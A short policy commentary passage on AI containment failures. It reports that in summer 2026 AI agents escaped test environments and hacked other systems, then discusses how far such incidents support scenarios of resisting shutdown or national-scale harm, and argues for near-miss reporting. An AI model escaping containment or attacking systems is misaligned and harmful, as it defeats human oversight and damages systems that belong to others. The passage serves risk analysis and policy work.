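In summer 2026, AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI minister made a statement on the incidents on 7 September. It is therefore no longer reasonable to treat a loss of containment as a thought experiment, and officials writing a scenario can base its opening on real events.

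An escape from a test environment does not show that an agent could keep going once people tried to stop it, or that it could do damage on a national scale, so the rest of the scenario would still be conjecture. It also does little to help estimate how often a catastrophe might occur. Astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroids to large ones because they understand how size relates to frequency, but nobody has found such a relationship for AI failures. The near-miss reports that ministers are considering would at least give researchers a record of small AI failures.
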